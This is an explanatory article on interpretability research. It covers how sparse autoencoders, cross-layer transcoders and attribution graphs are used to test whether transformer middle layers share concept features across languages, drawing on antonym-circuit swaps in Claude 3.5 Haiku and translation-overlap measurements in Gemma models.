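# Concept features shared across languages and modalities in the middle layers of transformers

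## How a model's middle layers are read with a dictionary of features

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The text may be English, Arabic or program code, and many recent models also accept images and speech, but the network converts every input into long lists of numbers. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. They split the lists into parts called features, which often correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or text in French.

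Around the middle of a model, many features respond to one concept whatever the language of the text, and some also respond to pictures of it. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) point out in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* that if languages share internal representations, a single analysis of a model covers them all, whereas separate computations for each language would need separate analyses. The evidence for sharing comes from a handful of methods, and understanding them requires knowing how a transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text.

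### From token to prediction

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token, such as "bridge" in "the Golden Gate bridge", into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer then reads this vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream.

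Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, which is how "Golden" and "Gate" can affect the vector at "bridge". The block after it, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function (these units are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither block overwrites the stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the final vector is therefore a plain sum,

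$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell}\left(h^{\ell} + m^{\ell}\right),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $h^{\ell}$ and $m^{\ell}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $\ell$. An output matrix then converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

Whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. A researcher can therefore examine the vector at any layer. One technique, the logit lens, applies the output matrix to that vector to see which words it would produce. The middle layers lie between the layers that assemble tokens into words and the layers that prepare the next token. Their position varies between models, so a layer number means little without the total number of layers.

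### Why single neurons are a poor guide

A single neuron can be hard to match to a concept because it may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition is the usual explanation for why each neuron takes part in representing many concepts. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network can give each concept its own direction with only a little overlap. This helps only if few concepts are active at once. Otherwise, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains, interference between the overlapping directions cancels the benefit.

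Training a model without superposition does not solve the problem. Bricken and colleagues tried it and explain why it fails with a small calculation. Suppose four situations are equally likely, each has its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only in situation A, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it is on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two situations.

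### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions and few are active at a time, one can try to recover them after training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds the features up again:

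$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $w_i$ is the encoder's weight vector for feature $i$, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $b_i$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

The squared term rewards an accurate copy, and the other term penalizes every active feature. The objective uses no labels or translations. People name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

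As an invented example, suppose there are four features and the stream has only three numbers. Let the vector at some token be $x = (4.1,\ 3.0,\ 0.2)$, let each $w_i$ equal $d_i$, let every $b_i$ be $-0.5$, and let $b_{\text{dec}}$ be zero.

| Feature | Direction $d_i$ | $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | (1, 0, 0) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| French text | (0, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
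| question | (0, 0, 1) | −0.3 | 0 |
| cooking | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −2.8 | 0 |

The SAE represents the token as "bridge" plus "French text" and reconstructs $(3.6,\ 2.5,\ 0)$, with an error of $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$. Four features fit into three numbers because "question" and "cooking" rarely occur together. If both were present at strength 4, their directions would add up to $(-2.4,\ 0,\ 7.2)$ and the encoder would output 6.7 for each instead of 4.

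Templeton and colleagues trained feature dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. They used the residual stream halfway through the model because it takes less compute to process than the MLP neurons and because they expected to find abstract features there. Their three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance, so the dictionaries may miss as much as a third of what the vectors carried, and a count of shared features leaves that part out. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

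Newer SAEs use different rules for when a feature counts as active. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Google's Gemma models use JumpReLU, which zeroes any activation below a threshold learned for that feature, while TopK dictionaries for the Qwen and Llama models keep only the $k$ largest activations. The choice of rule affects any count of the features two texts share.

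### From features to computations

An SAE describes what the stream contains at one place and leaves open how a feature there brings about another one further on, because the MLP blocks with their mixed neurons lie in between. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used to get past this obstacle, is a dictionary that stands in for those blocks. Its features read the stream $x^{\ell}$ at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs $m^{\ell}$ of that layer and all later ones:

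$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'} .$$

A CLT predicts the result of a computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Because one CLT feature can write to many layers, a CLT can also describe the computation in fewer steps. On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" steps, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. However, this shortening makes the CLT's causal structure differ from the model's own. When the researchers replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest CLT, the top prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test set contained only prompts that the original model had got right with less than 80% confidence.

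An attribution graph applies the CLT to a single prompt. The researchers add back whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the substitute gives exactly the model's output. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution (the earlier feature's activation times a weight) becomes an arrow in the graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path leads from "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another leads from the features for Jordan through basketball features to "basketball". Full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune them, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group similar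 features by hand. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph does not explain how they formed. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not why attention went back to that word.

A graph of this kind is a hypothesis about the model, which researchers test with interventions. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Steering adds, removes or rescales a feature during a run, and can set it to strengths that never occur naturally. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and set the features for the final digit 6 to the negative of their normal value. The model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed correct while the last digit changed, as expected from the graph's separate paths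 for magnitude and final digit. The researchers caution against reading much into the exact wrong digits.

Steering can also expose features that merely accompany a behaviour. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that start a translation in Gemma 2 2B. They found 22 that were regularly active under four combinations of instruction, source language and target language, then tested each by doubling it and by setting it to zero. Only one, in layer 10 of 26, behaved like a switch. Doubling it raised an automatic score of translation quality by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and zeroing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. With the feature zeroed, the model sometimes commented in English on an article it should have translated into Chinese. The same procedure in Gemma 3 4B also gave 22 recurring features and one switch. But Nguyen and colleagues tested the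 features one at a time, so the other 21 may still have an effect as a group.

### What "shared" can mean

A shared feature is active for the same meaning in several languages. For example, Bogdanov and Huang found features that are active on the verb introducing the answer in solutions to maths problems, whatever form the verb takes in each language. A language-specific feature is active mainly in one language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe a small set of these features in the final layers that are active very often. By intervening on them, the researchers could suppress one output language and substitute another. The difference between shared and language-specific features is a matter of degree, and Harrasse and colleagues score each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (active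 equally often in all five languages they studied). A cross-modal feature is active for the same concept in different kinds of input. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature found by Templeton and colleagues also responds to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary on text alone.

Researchers who say that two languages "share" a representation may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not settle the others.

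The same feature can fire on a text and on its translation. Researchers list the features active on each version and count those that appear in both lists. This count doesn't measure how strongly each feature is active or how later layers use it.

The claim that representations lie close together rests on comparing whole vectors, which requires no dictionary. Some studies measure the angle between the vectors for a sentence and its translation. Bogdanov and Huang use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether maths problems with similar vectors in English also have similar vectors in French. Applying the same rotation to all the French vectors would not change the CKA score, even if quite different features were then active.

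The claim that one can be swapped for the other without changing the result is about function, and only an intervention can test it. The semantic hub hypothesis, which proposes that all languages and modalities meet in one common space, draws on claims about both closeness and function, so the distinction matters there too.

A feature can be active in two languages without its values being interchangeable between them. Suppose the "bridge" feature from the table has a value of 3.6 on a French sentence and 8 on its English translation, and a later layer promotes "San Francisco" only when the value exceeds 5. Copying the French value into the English run would then remove the prediction.

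Bogdanov and Huang had five small models solve the same school maths problems in six languages and kept the problems that a model solved correctly in all six. They took the model's residual vectors for the same problem in two languages and encoded both with an SAE. For the features active in both, they replaced one language's values with the other's. They added back the part of the vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that the swap was the only change, and let the run continue. In Gemma 3 4B at layer 15 of 34, 96.5% of the active features were common to both languages, but swapping their values still changed the model's top next-token prediction just before the answer in 63.3% of cases.

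That figure concerns one token and does not mean that the final answer was wrong. A swap at this layer also replaces about 124 values at once. In Llama 3.2 3B, where the two languages shared only 4 to 6% of active features, a swap replaces a handful and changes the prediction in 9 to 18% of cases. Bogdanov and Huang therefore divide the disturbance by the number of features swapped when comparing layers. The 96.5% overlap is also less impressive than it looks, because Gemma's active features were largely the same even for two different problems. In one control, values from a different problem disturbed the output about as much as values from the same one. Much of the overlap must come from features that are active on almost any maths text.

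Making feature activations more similar across languages also did not always make them more interchangeable. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second SAE with an extra objective that pulls together the feature activations for the same problem in different languages. In Gemma, this raised CKA at all 16 layers they examined but made swaps more disruptive per feature at every one. In two Qwen models, the same training raised CKA and made swaps less disruptive at all 25 layers.

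## One question in three languages: a circuit traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Bogdanov and Huang swapped many features at once and measured how often the output changed. A more targeted experiment replaces one part of a computation and checks whether the output changes in the way the researchers predicted. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese:

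- The opposite of "small" is "
- Le contraire de "petit" est "
- “小”的反义词是“

The model continues with "large" or "big" in English, "grand" in French and "大" in Chinese. Each prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer in the right language. The researchers trained a CLT with 30 million features on Haiku and drew an attribution graph for each prompt.

### Operation, operand and language

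Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into an operation (finding the antonym), an operand ("small") and an output language. The three graphs have very similar layouts.

In the French prompt, the operand is "petit". Early features at this word respond to smallness, and also to "small" and "小". The tokenizer splits "contraire" into "contr" and "aire", which the model has to combine before it can activate features for the concept. At the final quotation mark, antonym features become active in the middle layers. These normally fire just before a text gives the opposite of a recent adjective. Together, the "small" and "antonym" features then activate features that promote words for "large" in many languages. The French graph also contains a weaker group of features that predict some word for a size.

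Information about the output language follows a separate path through the circuit. In the first few layers, again at the final quotation mark, some features respond to an opening quotation mark in French text and others to the beginning of a French document. English and Chinese have their own equivalents. Lindsey and colleagues call this part of the circuit equivariant, meaning that it plays the same role in each language but uses different features. The French features activate a group of features that promotes "large" specifically in French, and the model outputs "grand".

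The researchers describe the groups for "small", "antonym" and "say large" as multilingual because texts in many languages activate their features, and because 20 of the 27 features are active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 appear in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active on the Chinese prompt, for example, but contribute too little there to stay in the graph. The researchers had already placed these 27 features in the multilingual groups, so neither count measures how much of the whole computation the languages share.

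### Swapping one part at a time

The researchers tested the graphs by intervening in Haiku itself. In each test they set one group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value and added a group from another prompt. They had fixed the groups and their labels before they measured any effects. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these strengths and top predictions:

| Swap | Where | Removed / added | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
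|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | Final quotation mark, middle layers | −5× / +6× | little | minuscule | Chinese for "tiny" |
| "Small" to "hot" | The adjective, early layers | −0.5× / +1.5× | cold | froid | Chinese for "cold" |
| One language to another | Final quotation mark, first few layers | −5× / +6× | 大 (to Chinese) | big (to English) | grand (to French) |

For the first swap, Lindsey and colleagues took synonym features from the English prompt 'A synonym of "small" is "' and inserted them into the runs in all three languages. Each time, the model produced a synonym in that run's language. The feature groups that promote "large" fell to between 0 and 20% of their normal activity, while the groups for "small" and for the language stayed at 100%. Features for the operation taken from an English prompt can therefore have the same effect in a French or Chinese run.

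However, the added features had to be six times as strong as on the prompt they came from. The new answer overtook the old one at around four times. Features do not reach such strengths in ordinary text, and they may have been needed here because the English features fit the French and Chinese circuits badly.

A different experiment in the same paper makes this less likely. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", using features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California or Georgia at twice their normal activation, the model answered "Sacramento" or "Atlanta". Features for British Columbia, China or the Byzantine Empire also produced the matching capital, but at eight times the normal activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may fit less naturally into a circuit about US states. If English synonym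 features fitted poorly into French and Chinese, those prompts would probably need stronger steering than the English prompt. But the crossover came at about the same strength in all three languages, so the need for strong steering probably has a cause common to all three. Perhaps the CLT captures only part of the way the model represents the operation, and the rest keeps pushing towards "large".

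The synonym and antonym features are also partly aligned rather than opposite. Every synonym feature's encoder vector has a positive inner product with every antonym feature's encoder vector, so an activation that excites one tends to excite the other. This makes sense because both respond to a request for a related word. Suppressing the antonym features is not the same as asking for a synonym, so the researchers had to add the synonym features too.

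Swapping "small" for "hot" required a much weaker intervention than the synonym swap. Many features seem to respond only to the words themselves, but Lindsey and colleagues chose the size and temperature features because these had the most influence on the answer in the graph. They took the temperature features from an English prompt and added them at 1.5 times their normal activation. The model then gave the word for "cold" in each language, and the groups that promote "large" fell to 12% or less. This is better evidence of interchangeability than the synonym result because the later layers received values close to those that might occur in ordinary text. It also means that the antonym part of the circuit can work on a new operand from another language.

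In the language swap, the researchers replaced the features that detect the language of the prompt. They turned English into Chinese, Chinese into French and French into English, and each time the model gave the word for "large" in the new language. The swap therefore changed the language of the output but not the concept. However, the language features were not completely separate from the rest of the circuit. In each swap, one of the five other groups of features in the diagram fell to between 18 and 39% of its normal activity. The others mostly stayed at 100% or slightly above, but in one swap two of them dropped to 65 and 76%.

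Some of the agreement between the graphs and these tests follows from the procedure. Lindsey and colleagues apply each change up to a chosen layer and hold the activations before that layer at the changed values, so effects on earlier features must match the graph's direct effects. They therefore give most weight to the model's outputs, where the procedure does not guarantee agreement.

The tests in Haiku are also more lenient than the swaps by Bogdanov and Huang, who counted any change in the top prediction as a disturbance. Lindsey and colleagues changed the meaning on purpose and made the intervention strong enough for the new answer to become the top prediction. A feature could pass this test and still have quite different typical values in French and English, like the invented "bridge" feature in the previous section. Both meaning swaps inserted features from English, so they do not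 show whether features from a French or Chinese prompt would work equally well in an English run.

### The step that runs through attention

The graphs leave out how "small" becomes "large". According to Lindsey and colleagues, the antonym features help cause this change by affecting which positions the model's attention heads copy from. Each head, one of several in an attention block, scores the earlier positions in the text and copies information from those with high scores, and it can transform the information in the process. Attribution graphs hold the scores fixed, so they can't show how the antonym features influence those scores. The researchers call this a kind of counterexample to their method because a crucial part of the circuit is missing.

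Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt. Leaving aside scaling and the treatment of word order, a head computes its score from the residual stream at two positions, the one it is working on ($x_q$) and the one it might read from ($x_k$). If an SAE has rewritten both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

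$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{terms for biases and SAE errors}.$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is a matrix specific to the head, and $f$ and $d$ are feature activations and directions as before. A large term means that a feature at the current position and another at the earlier position together increase the head's attention from the current position to the earlier one. Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer instead of a CLT because the number of routes through the heads between two CLT features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. This choice lost the simple linear account of the MLP blocks that transcoders provide.

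They found that a limited set of attention heads connects "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" at the current position help determine where these heads attend. When they suppressed these features in calculating the attention scores, "grand" became much less likely and the model began to predict "petit" itself and words with similar meanings, such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features at the earlier position had a similar but smaller effect.

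This fits with earlier work on other models. The forum post *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examined how individual attention heads transform what they copy, and found heads that turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south" in models of various sizes and designs. Such a head could perform the antonym operation, with the "opposite" features making it attend to the right word.

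The follow-up fills the gap for French only. The features before and after the step are largely the same in the three languages, so the same heads plausibly perform this step in English and Chinese, but confirming that would require comparing the heads. The explanation of the attention scores is also incomplete. Positions compete for a head's attention, so why a head reads from "petit" depends partly on why it does not read from the other words. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for those inhibitory effects by hand.

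### English as the default output

The three languages share the middle of the circuit, but the path from there to the output is more direct for English. Lindsey and colleagues found that the multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on the corresponding words in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on the additional features that promote "large" in a single language.

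The features for English quotation marks promote the English word "large" mainly by double inhibition. They suppress other features that would suppress the English word and promote its equivalents in other languages. Their direct effect on the features that promote "large" in English is weak and mixed. For one English quotation-mark feature, the strongest negative connection is to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and demotes it in other languages, especially English.

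An example with invented numbers shows why this makes English the default. Suppose the shared "say large" features add 3 to the score of "large" and 1 to the score of "grand", and a Romance-language feature adds 4 to "grand" and subtracts 2 from "large". When the Romance-language feature is active, "grand" wins by 5 to 1. If English quotation marks switch it off, "large" wins by 3 to 1, even though nothing has specifically promoted English.

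Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features in the middle layers are multilingual and that English is the default for output. This default does not mean that Haiku first finds an English word and then translates it. The distinction affects other evidence on whether models work internally in English, particularly logit lens results. If a shared feature has its strongest direct connections to English words, reading it through the output matrix will tend to give English words even when the feature responds equally to every language.

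The evidence that English is the default comes from weights and graph connections around one pair of adjectives. The language swaps do not test this directly, because the researchers always suppressed one language's features and added another's. A more direct test would be to suppress the French features, add nothing, and check whether the model answers in English.

### From a few prompts to a general claim

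Lindsey and colleagues found similar results when they asked the model three further questions in each language: the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. The translations of each question have no input tokens in common, yet they activated the same important features. For Peru, these were features for the country, for capitals and for saying "Lima". Across the prompts, the shared features made up between 0.8 and 2.6% of the nodes in a graph, but between 10 and 58% of the paths ran through them.

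That is a large influence for so few nodes, but between 42 and 90% of the paths run entirely through other nodes, which may be shared, specific to one language or impossible to interpret. The question about gold is an easier test than the others because the answer is "Au" in all three languages, so the model doesn't have to choose an output language.

All these prompts are short and ask for a single well-known answer. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context but not how often it does. Their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. If circuits with clean, shared features are also the easiest to read, this selection would make sharing look more common than it is. For a broader estimate, the researchers counted the features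 that translated paragraphs have in common, a method that does not require a readable graph.

Work on other models suggests that the broad outline extends beyond Haiku. Harrasse and colleagues applied CLTs and attribution graphs to models they had trained themselves. They also found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific decoding in later layers. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have reproduced many of the original paper's findings in small open models. Their report on the Neuronpedia website, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, includes a graph for the French antonym prompt in Gemma 2 2B.

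The joint report also explains that a few graphs cannot settle the general question, because each graph records how the model computed a single answer. Three graphs for "small" do not establish how Haiku finds the opposite of adjectives in general, although the swap to "hot" extends the result to one more adjective. The replicators also found that unexplained error nodes often block the important paths.

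A transcoder can also split up structure that the model represents as a whole. Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show separate features for different combinations of digits, but not the helix. If the model represented the relation between two languages with a similar geometric pattern, a graph might split it into separate features that don't show the pattern. The count of 27 features in the antonym circuit also depends on how this particular CLT happened to divide the model's activity.

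Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for a general audience, draws a wider conclusion. It describes a shared abstract space in which a model can think before it translates the result into a particular language. The article also cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it reveals may be artefacts of the tools. The swaps are good evidence that Haiku uses common features for the concepts in the antonym circuit and chooses the language of the answer separately. They are much weaker evidence about longer texts, or about ideas that have a word in one language but not in another.

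Anthropic also suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. The antonym experiments do not test this, because Haiku's training data almost certainly included the words for "small" and "large" many times in all three languages. A direct test would be to teach a model a new fact only in French and then ask about it in Chinese.

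## Measuring overlap between translations, and the effect of model size

Lindsey and colleagues based their broader estimate on counts of active features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model.

### The overlap score

The researchers took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, with translations into French and Chinese that Claude had written. They ran each version through the model and listed the features that were active anywhere in the text. A feature that fires on a single word counts as much as one that fires throughout. For each paragraph, each pair of languages and each layer, they then divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of active features, this overlap score is

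$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose 400 features in some layer are active on an English paragraph and 380 on its French translation, with 260 active on both. The number active on at least one of the texts is 400 + 380 − 260 = 520, so the score is 260/520 = 0.50. If only 120 were active on both, 660 would be active on at least one, and the score would be 0.18.

When two texts have the same number of active features, a score of 0.50 means that about two thirds of the features active on each text are also active on the other, not half. The score cannot reach 1 when one text has more active features than the other. If 400 features are active on one text and 200 on the other, it cannot exceed 0.5, even if all 200 are also active on the first text.

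As a baseline, Lindsey and colleagues computed the same score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Coincidence alone would produce almost no overlap, since random draws of 400 and 380 features from a dictionary of a million would share 0.15 features on average. But unrelated paragraphs can still overlap because some features respond to things nearly all paragraphs contain, such as commas or the ends of sentences. If the 0.18 in the example came from unrelated paragraphs, what the two translated texts have in common would have to explain the other 0.32 of their 0.50 score. Lindsey and colleagues reason that if the same features are active on translations but not on unrelated texts, the model must represent the content in a form common to both languages.

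The baseline doesn't remove all superficial overlap, however. An English paragraph about Paris in 1998 and its French translation both contain "Paris" and "1998", and an unrelated paragraph probably contains neither. Features for those tokens would raise the translation's score even though they represent only strings of characters.

### Overlap by depth

In Haiku, features at the beginning and end of the model are highly specific to one language, and the overlap between translations is greatest in the middle. This fits with early layers assembling words and late layers preparing the next token, since both depend on the language.

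Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found a similar rise and fall in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The test used 300 sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything. Karne could therefore change the script and nothing else. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases of the sentences, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Karne used SAEs with 16,384 features each and recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence. These are the overlap scores, averaged over all layers:

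| Texts compared | What differs | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

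About 22 features were active per text at layer 31, halfway through the model. A score of 0.39 therefore means the two texts share about 13 features, and a score of 0.13 about five.

The score for English and Russian paraphrases drops in the first layer or two, rises to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines. Serbian and Russian in the same script overlap strongly from the early layers and diverge in the second half of the model. The overlap between Serbian texts in different scripts stays high until it drops sharply near the output. The early-layer results are hard to compare with Haiku's because Karne examined only the last token, which is usually the same full stop in every version, while Lindsey and colleagues included every word.

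Karne's table also gives a realistic upper limit, which the test in Haiku lacked. Rewording an English sentence in English already reduces the overlap to 0.63, so the 0.39 for English and Russian should be compared with 0.63 rather than 1. Much of the shortfall from 1 comes from the change of wording. Some of the missing overlap in Haiku is probably also unrelated to the change of language, although a translation by Claude may stay closer to the original than a paraphrase does.

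### The smaller model

Lindsey and colleagues ran the same test on what they call only "the smaller model". It is probably the 18-layer language model that Ameisen and colleagues used to develop attribution graphs, since the two are companion papers published together. Haiku had higher overlap than the smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs that do not share an alphabet.

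This second result is more informative. English and French share many names and word fragments, so even a model with no abstract features would have some overlap between them. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which tracked features for subject–verb agreement through the training of the multilingual model BLOOM, suggests that a shared script produces a high overlap of token-specific features from the start. English and Chinese share far fewer names and word fragments, so a larger overlap between them is more likely to come from features for meaning.

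Languages with different scripts can still share features that are unrelated to a text's meaning. In BLOOM, most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from features that detect punctuation and brackets, although Hindi has its own script. These features should also be active on unrelated paragraphs, so a comparison of two models needs to measure how much each model's overlap between translations exceeds its overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

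Anthropic's article for a general audience states that shared circuitry increases with model scale, and that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features between languages" compared with a smaller model. The article does not specify the layer, the pair of languages, or whether the figure accounts for the baseline. The research paper describes the same experiment but claims only a higher degree of generalization.

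A ratio such as "more than twice" can describe quite different results depending on the measure of overlap. Suppose the overlap score $J$ doubles from 0.25 in a small model to 0.50 in a large one. If both texts have the same number of active features, the fraction of one text's features that are also active on the other is $2J/(1+J)$, which rises from 40% to 67%, a factor of 1.7. If unrelated paragraphs score 0.10 in both models, the excess over that baseline rises from 0.15 to 0.40, a factor of 2.7.

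The phrase "shared circuitry" also implies that features influence one another in similar ways across languages, which a count of active features doesn't measure. Lindsey and colleagues investigated these influences in each language for only a few prompts, and only in Haiku.

### What two models can show about scale

Comparing two models shows which one has more overlap, but it can't establish a trend with size. Even if size made no difference, other factors would give the larger model more overlap about half the time. Several differences between the two models could have produced the gap.

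Training data could explain some of the difference between the models. If Haiku saw more Chinese than the smaller model did, it had more chances to connect Chinese words to the features it uses for English. Harrasse and colleagues found that the training mixture affects overlap. As the share of English in training rose from 20% to 90%, the overlap between features for English and for other languages rose from about 77% to 84%.

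Karne's experiment suggests how exposure could matter even within one model. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content, then checked whether they also fired on the Serbian translation in Latin and Cyrillic script. At layer 16 of 62, the features failed to fire in about 21% of cases in either script. At layer 53, they failed in 26% of cases in Latin script and 35% in Cyrillic. The two versions have the same meaning and wording, so neither can explain the difference. Karne points out that Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages and that it is probably more common online in Latin script than in Cyrillic, so the features were least reliable on the form that the model had probably seen least. This evidence is indirect because it relies on estimates for the web rather than on Gemma's training data, but it makes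 it plausible that a model trained on less Chinese would have a lower English–Chinese overlap at any size.

The dictionaries also differ, since every model needs its own, and the score depends on how the dictionary divides up the model's activity. When Karne replaced the dictionaries of 16,384 features with dictionaries 16 times as large, all the scores for Gemma 3 27B fell, although the model was the same. A larger dictionary can lower the score partly because it may split a broad feature into narrower ones. If a feature for "small" splits into one that fires on English text and one that fires on Chinese text, the overlap disappears even though both may do the same job. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard the generalization they find as a lower bound. If Haiku's dictionary was the larger of the two, its size would have made Haiku's lead look smaller.

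Differences in dictionary quality are harder to predict. The forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* argues that the training penalty on active features favours CLTs that miss features in the middle layers. The CLT that moved seven "Copenhagen" steps into layer 1 shows how much a dictionary can rearrange a model's steps. Overlap peaks in the middle layers, so if one model's CLT missed more features there than the other's, the comparison at those layers would partly measure the difference between the dictionaries. Checking this would require dictionaries that reconstruct both models equally well at each depth.

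Finally, Haiku is the more capable model. A model that barely understands a Chinese paragraph cannot activate features for what the paragraph is about. Its low overlap with English would then mean that it lacks the concepts in Chinese, rather than that it stores them separately from the English ones. Lindsey and colleagues describe the other model as smaller and less capable, and suggest that general representations are linked to capability.

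This is a confound for the claim that greater size leads a model to merge knowledge that a smaller model keeps separate, but not for the weaker claim that larger models share more features between languages, whatever the reason. Researchers could test the stronger claim by comparing the models only on paragraphs about which the smaller model answers questions equally well in both languages.

### Tests on families of models

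Comparing models of different sizes within one family reduces differences in design and training. Karne repeated the overlap test on Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using the same sentences and type of dictionary. In all three, changing the script reduced the overlap less than changing the language did, and sentences with the same meaning overlapped much more than unrelated ones. The curves were noisier in the smallest model, and the baselines were nearly identical.

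Karne presents this as evidence that the pattern does not depend on size, and does not claim that overlap grows with model size. The result neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's finding. All three models had dictionaries of 16,384 features, although the larger models have longer activation vectors and probably represent more concepts. A dictionary of fixed size must omit or merge more of a large model's concepts, which could hide a real increase in sharing or create a false one. Karne also tested English against Russian rather than Chinese, and most of the growth in overlap may happen in models smaller than 1B.

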